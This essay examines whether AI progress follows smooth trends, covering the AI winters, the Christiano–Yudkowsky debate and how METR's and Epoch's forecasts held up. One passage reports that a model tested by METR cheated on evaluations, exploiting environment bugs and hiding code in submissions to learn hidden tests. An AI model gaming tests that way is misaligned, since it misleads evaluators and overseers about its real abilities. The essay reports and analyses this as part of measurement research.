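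In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its deepest, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 19% a year before the report and 23% a year after it, while the whole ACM grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books through the 1970s, although its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age.

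Haigh acknowledges that funding shrank in some places. In 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose, and the labs at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon depended heavily on that agency. But those labs were a small part of a field that was spreading to many universities. Their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad decade came to be remembered as the whole field's. If Haigh is right, selection made AI's history look less smooth than it was.

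SIGART's membership grew at about 21% a year from 1969 to 1978, but computer science as a whole was also growing fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later, according to Haigh's article on the 1980s, an increase of about 20% a year. On that comparison, AI was roughly keeping its share of computer science, which is less impressive than outgrowing the ACM but still far from an AI winter.

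The larger limitation is that counts of members and phrases measure interest, and a field can attract people while its results stall. Haigh himself writes that the key problems remained intractable and that textbooks mostly described specialised systems that rarely worked outside their demonstrations. His evidence therefore counts strongly against a general collapse of the field in the 1970s but shows little about whether AI was getting better at anything. Defenders of the usual account have the same problem, since a cut in funding does not measure performance either.

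Haigh accepts the second winter and calls it a two-decade slump. The term "AI winter" comes from the boom before it. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale (a different McDermott from XCON's) described a worst case in which the Pentagon's program disappointed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere, start-ups failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the stigma. He called it unlikely, but Haigh thinks it happened almost exactly as he described. Because of the renaming, word counts make this winter look longer and deeper than it was in laboratories. Speech recognition kept improving even as other Pentagon projects faltered, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the subtitle of *Between the Booms*, a later article on these years in Communications of the ACM, Haigh says that artificial intelligence got more interesting after people stopped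 caring.

### Does a stalled approach belong in the trend?

Someone who trusts the trend lines can accept all of this history and still say it doesn't matter, because a chart of the best performance at a task shows only the best system at each date. If expert systems stopped improving in 1989, no other program got worse, and the old systems dropped out of the calculation as soon as something better came along. In the example of the five paradigms with a shared frontier, adding the failures likewise left the line where it was.

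This reply is right when the aim is to describe the past, provided the chart follows a single task that someone kept measuring. The Swedish chess list, which began in 1984 and continued through the second AI winter, meets both conditions. The collapse of the expert systems market is no reason to correct it, nor is the failure of the Fifth Generation project a reason to correct METR's trend line.

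Failures can't lower a frontier, but that doesn't show that the frontier was rising on the tasks expert systems did. Nobody has a curve for configuring computers or diagnosing blood infections that runs from the 1970s to today's models, so we don't know whether the frontier on those tasks kept rising after the rule-based programs stalled. There is no curve for AI as a whole for those years either.

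The reply also fails for a different question, whether today's driver will keep producing gains. That question is about one approach, so the right comparison is with other approaches at a similar stage, whether or not they ended up on the frontier. Suppose a forecaster lists three drivers, all of which kept producing gains for a decade after their first big success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, estimates the chance of another success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* cases. That gives 80%. Adding three approaches that stalled, such as expert systems, the perceptron and the neural networks of the 1980s, lowers the estimate to 50%.

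Six cases is a tiny sample, and another historian would choose and count them differently. But any list that leaves out stalled approaches can only make the next stall look less likely.

A forecast for the whole frontier moves less. The frontier keeps rising if the current driver continues, or if it stalls and a replacement arrives in time. Suppose the chance of a timely replacement is 60%:

| Chance that the driver continues | Chance that the frontier keeps rising, 60% chance of a replacement | The same, 20% chance of a replacement |
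|---|---|---|
| 80% (survivors only) | 92% | 84% |
| 50% (stalled cases added) | 80% | 60% |

If the odds of a replacement are good, including the stalled cases lowers the forecast for the frontier from 92% to 80%, so someone who cares only about the frontier can nearly ignore them. If the odds are poor, the forecast falls from 84% to 60%. The stalled cases are the evidence for which odds apply, because a list of drivers that kept going doesn't show how long people waited for a successor. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, which suggests a long wait. Senator's chronology is more encouraging because it lists statistical learning, data mining and web search in the same years, along with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997.

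The old stalls may also be a poor guide to today's AI. Senator, who uses the expert systems boom as a guide to the present one, points out that language models absorb knowledge from text, whereas people had to write it into XCON by hand. Soloway found that half of the rules changed each year, but that upkeep came from writing rules and should not apply in the same form to language models. Many expert systems ran on specialised Lisp computers, which were made in small numbers, mainly for research labs, and lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines, whereas today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world.

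Gill's results make the comparison with expert systems harder to dismiss. The systems most often fell out of use because of unwilling users, departing staff and changing priorities, and a company using a language model can have the same problems. A technical flaw in rules would have been less relevant to a method without rules. These organizational problems would mostly affect how widely people use AI and how much they pay for it. They would affect benchmark scores only later, through the money available for the next training run.

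## Forecast tests of trends chosen in hindsight

Disputes over which stalled approaches to count are hard to settle because there are few cases and historians choose them. A trend line can be tested more directly, by recording its forecast and later comparing it with what happened. METR's line and Epoch's index are now old enough for a first test, and an argument from 2021 shows why one was needed.

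### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both study how to keep advanced AI from harming people and expect it to transform the world. In September 2021 they argued for several hours in a chat room about how suddenly that would happen. Christiano expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it ever doubles within one, and he put the chance of the opposite at about 30%.

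He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and a slightly worse version of something very valuable is still worth a lot. If many people want the thing, one of them will build the worse version first. This argument only applies where many people and a lot of money are involved, so he does expect jumps in neglected fields.

This lets him choose a measure in advance, since progress should be smooth on whatever people are paying to improve. He used this reasoning to answer Yudkowsky's example of the step from chimpanzees to humans. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so that ability could improve suddenly once it started to matter. AI companies, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful.

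Yudkowsky accepts that you can find a smooth line under almost anything, but objects that people find it afterwards and that it doesn't show when the important changes will come. One of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, a reaction has shrunk about 22,000-fold if *k* is 0.999 and grown about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. A chart of *k* would have shown steady progress, and only someone who understood the physics would have known that 1 was the threshold. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that this carries over to AI, because he sees nothing there that corresponds to the loss of neutrons that makes a weak reaction die out.

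Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts the next word. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted from those scores which abilities would appear at which point. You could extend the trend to estimate the score around 2027, but not to predict what a model with that score could do. Yudkowsky called it a "shell game" to cite a smooth underlying trend and then promise that abilities would also improve smoothly.

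Christiano answered that he would make gradual forecasts for any measure Yudkowsky liked, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or the benchmarks then in use. This is a good reply to the charge of hindsight, since a forecaster who lets his opponent pick the measure can't have picked it for its smooth trend. But Yudkowsky expects many of the same measures to rise steadily until shortly before a catastrophe. Their predictions are therefore nearly the same for years, and a steady trend can't settle their disagreement.

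Christiano's exception for neglected fields also leaves some room for hindsight, because when a small team makes a leap, a defender can always say that the team was alone in its field. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many more were working on flight, including balloons and airships. Christiano answers that he means broad goals that people care about a lot, and that sudden overtaking accounts for only a small share of progress towards them.

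### AlphaGo, measured three ways

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued most about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky considers it a clear break in the trend. Christiano worked through the numbers in their chat, and the results depend on the unit and on which version of the program you count.

Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the head start that a weaker player needs. Before AlphaGo, programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. Christiano took one stone as roughly 230 Elo points and the earlier rate as roughly 200 points a year. His figures, with the same subtraction of elapsed years that AI Impacts uses, give:

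| System and unit | Gain over the best programs of 2012 | Years of progress at the old rate | Years elapsed | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo as first published, in stones | 4–5 stones | 4–5 | 4 | 0–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), in stones | 12–13 stones | 12–13 | 5 | 7–8 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), in Elo | 3,200 points | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Christiano reduced his estimates because some of the gain came from running the programs on more hardware. He had started the calculation thinking AlphaGo was not a big break, but he moved from "6 years ahead" to a final best guess of about 10 years, which would barely count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

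Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He asked what the chess record would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps, and suspected that somebody had tried metrics until one made the past look predictable. Christiano could reply that the graph showing one stone of progress a year dated from before AlphaGo. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten was willing to believe that Elo ratings inside DeepMind from 2014 to 2018 would have made a continuous line. But that covers only four of computer Go's 54 years, at one company, and the commenter thought that someone could always find a metric, group or period that a straight line roughly fits. Another commenter added that the parts of AlphaGo had all appeared in public papers years earlier, so the work could have been gradual for the people doing it even if it was sudden for everyone else.

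Two people extrapolated the Go trend before anyone knew the result. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita calculated that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, and it took five. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that at the current rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade, and it took two years. AlphaGo therefore looks roughly on schedule or about eight years early, depending on which forecast you remember.

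Yamashita's success also depended on a new method. The leading programs of 2011 relied on tree search, which picks a move by playing out many simulated games, and progress with it later slowed. Someone who had redone his calculation at the start of 2015 would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate. Gwern argues that an envelope of S-curves continues only if somebody finds the next curve. DeepMind found it by adding neural networks to tree search. According to Gwern, programs that used tree search alone were still much weaker than human champions in 2021.

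### Reference class tennis, and one small test

Alexander complained that both men kept falling back into reference class tennis. Yudkowsky's cases were Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, human evolution, AlphaGo and AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins). Christiano's were the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, ships, computers and world output. Christiano said that his side had looked at every example it could find, and asked for technologies other than nuclear weapons that had made such a sudden difference. Even a complete list would not settle which examples resemble AI.

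In the one small test they managed, Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected the history of chess ratings to look like. Yudkowsky guessed a slight jump with IBM's Deep Blue, then a levelling off, then another jump with DeepMind's programs, though he added that he had no strong opinion. Christiano then posted the Swedish list, which favours his side because it has no large jump at either point. But the list never included Deep Blue or DeepMind's AlphaZero, because the association tested programs that ran on ordinary computers.

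### Why new data make a fair test

In the earlier example, 20 metrics each had a one in ten chance of looking straight by luck. If one of them instead follows a truly steady process, and so looks straight in every period, then on average 2.9 metrics will look straight, and a metric picked for its straightness has about a 34% chance of being the steady one. Data from another period can test that pick. The steady metric is certain to look straight again, while a lucky one has only a one in ten chance, so if the picked metric looks straight again, the chance that it is the steady one rises to 84%. If it doesn't, its earlier straightness was luck.

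The period after a trend was chosen is informative because nobody used it to choose the metric. To keep the test fair, the forecaster has to fix the metric, axis, starting date and rate before the new data arrive, and say how large an error would count as a miss. Otherwise the forecaster can search for a tidy line again, using the longer record.

People may also check only the famous trends. A trend that failed in its first year rarely gets a follow-up article, so published checks can themselves have survivorship bias. Farmer and Lafond avoided part of this problem by making thousands of forecasts with one fixed rule. For AI there are only a handful of forecasts, and none extends as far as two years ahead.

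### METR's line after March 2025

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

| Doubling time, starting from 60 minutes | Forecast for Opus 4.6 | Measured value as a multiple of the forecast |
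|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.1 hours | 3.9 |
| 4 months | 7.2 hours | 1.7 |
| 3.2 months | 12 hours | 1 |

At the seven-month rate, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in March 2027, 13 months later than it did. The measure kept rising, but much faster than the paper's main figure implied.

Measurement error could explain the miss only if both values were wrong by METR's usual margin, a factor of two, in opposite directions. The true rise would then have been from two hours to six, the threefold gain that the seven-month rate predicts. But an unlucky choice of tasks would tend to push both values the same way. The 60-minute figure also predates METR's correction of March 2026, while the 12-hour figure includes it, but the correction accounts for at most about a third of a doubling and the forecast was off by nearly two. Even the 7 hours that METR got without the publicly solved tasks is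 more than twice the forecast.

Under the random-walk model from the theory section, a fit of 0.98 over six years implies random yearly shocks of about 0.7 doublings, so a forecast one year ahead is typically off by about that much. Measurement error adds a similar amount, and the combined error is about one doubling. The miss was about twice that, which should happen roughly one time in twenty if the rate had not changed. This is fairly good evidence, but not proof, that the rate had changed.

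METR suspected from the start that progress had sped up in 2024, and a fit to the recent models alone gave a doubling time of about four months. The same publication therefore contained two trend lines, and the one fitted to fewer data points gave the better forecast. The slower line was the headline, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months. Someone who learns the trend from that article will think that the headline forecast came true.

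### Newer results from METR

The test became harder to continue after Opus 4.6. In June, METR (2026) started to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, and it did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the hidden tests.

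A model that attempts a long task eight times might succeed honestly twice, succeed by cheating twice and fail four times. Its success rate is 50% if METR counts cheating as success, 25% if it counts cheating as failure and 33% if it excludes the cheated attempts. Depending on the rule, the model's 50% horizon could be that task's length or well below it. A forecaster in 2025 could hardly have specified which rule to use, because earlier models rarely cheated enough for the choice to matter.

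In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

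Reinforcement learning, the current driver of progress, is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's earlier suite consisted largely of such tasks, so its trend may describe the kind of work that reinforcement learning suits best. METR's update also replaces some of the tasks, so a trend that continues on the new tasks is weaker confirmation of the 2025 forecast than one that continued on the old ones.

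### Epoch's index came closer

In October 2025, Epoch projected that its index would rise 0.55 units a year on its original scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on that scale and about 126 on the current one, while GPT-5 scored 2.65 and 150, so one old unit equals about 23 new points and the projection comes to about 13 points a year. The leading model's score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The projection implied 164 for September 2026, so the index was about three months ahead of it.

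The fitted rates from before and after the end of 2025 are also similar. Epoch put the recent rate at about 15 points a year with data up to December 2025, and at 14 with data up to September 2026. The two fits start a few months apart and share most of their data, which partly explains their agreement, but eight months of new models clearly did not change the rate much.

Epoch also re-estimates every model when new scores come in. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1 rose from 142.3 to 142.7 between two editions, equivalent to only about ten days of progress. The change of scale matters more, because Epoch revised its method at the same time and the conversion of 23 points per unit is rough.

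METR's line missed by a factor of four while Epoch's was nearly right, though both followed the same models, mostly because the fits started at different dates. The faster recent period dominates Epoch's fit from 2023 but not METR's from 2019. By Epoch's formula for turning index values into time horizons, its rate after April 2024 corresponds to a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the 3.2 months implied by METR's two measurements. Either series would have given a good forecast if fitted from 2024 and one that was too low if fitted from 2019.

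### Which models to count

In November METR also reported on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, after working with the company's internal data from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

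Epoch's figures for the whole field don't clearly show a doubling of the pace. The blogger thezvi explains part of the difference in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He grants that public models alone could support a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks that reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are added, which raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Leaving unreleased models out of the public record made progress look steadier here.

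One company's curve can also accelerate when the frontier doesn't. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year and a company that has stayed 8 points behind catches up within a year. The company gains 23 points that year, about 1.5 times its old rate, while the frontier's rate hasn't changed. METR's attribution to AI use suggests that it sees more than catching up in the data, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

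### Experts who made forecasts

After their debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold.

Both forecasters had thought the outcome unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability, so someone who had found the two equally credible should now favour him by 2 to 1. The result is better evidence about the speed of progress than about its smoothness, since a person can be right that progress is gradual and still underestimate how fast it is.

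Forecasts of the past year's acceleration were also too low. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's central estimate of 2 is well above Greenblatt's forecast, though the low end of its range, 1.3 to 3, equals the top of Greenblatt's.

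Readers can still disagree about whether progress is ahead of or behind the same forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over AI research within a few years. Thezvi reads METR's report on Anthropic as showing progress several months ahead of that scenario. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds progress far behind it. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He reports that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

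Naam blames a selection effect in the benchmarks, which favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark over the messy ones in real jobs. He objects in particular to using Epoch's index to extend METR's horizons. For the leading model of September 2026, that method gives a horizon of about 46 hours, longer than a working week. His own data may be biased in the other direction. If staff hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length could stay flat while ability rises. He also has little data from Anthropic, the company for which METR reports the acceleration.

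### What a miss on the high side means

A trend chosen because it was unusually fast should tend to fall short of later forecasts, as the best of 50 technologies did in the earlier example. METR's measure instead rose faster than its trend predicted. This counts against the suspicion that the original trend was a lucky run, and Epoch's index shows no sign of one either. It does not support the claim of a constant rate, however. METR's series had no visible pause or collapse, but 12-hour tasks came within reach about a year sooner than the seven-month doubling time implied.

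Whether the forecast was too low or too high also depends on the measure. Progress ran ahead of the 2025 forecast on tasks that a computer can mark, but behind it on Naam's real tasks. A forecaster who had predicted only that "AI progress" would stay on trend could now pick a chart on which that prediction was right, too low or too high.

All of these checks cover a period when progress had a single driver. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, six months before METR's paper and about a year before Epoch's projection, so neither forecast was tested against a change of method. Even if METR is right that AI now speeds up research, the models still come from larger training runs and reinforcement learning. By Lindy's law, there was only about a one-in-six chance that an advance as large as the transformer would arrive in the 20 months after METR's paper.

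Testing a forecast across a real switch of methods means going back to 2012. A forecaster who extended the ImageNet record at its 2011 pace would have expected an error rate of about 16% in 2015. AlexNet reached that rate in 2012, and the 2015 winner was below 4%. That forecast was too high as well, but ImageNet and Go are both tasks on which a successor to the old method appeared. Nobody extrapolated a trend for the tasks that expert systems did, so there is no forecast to check for a case where the switch failed to happen.
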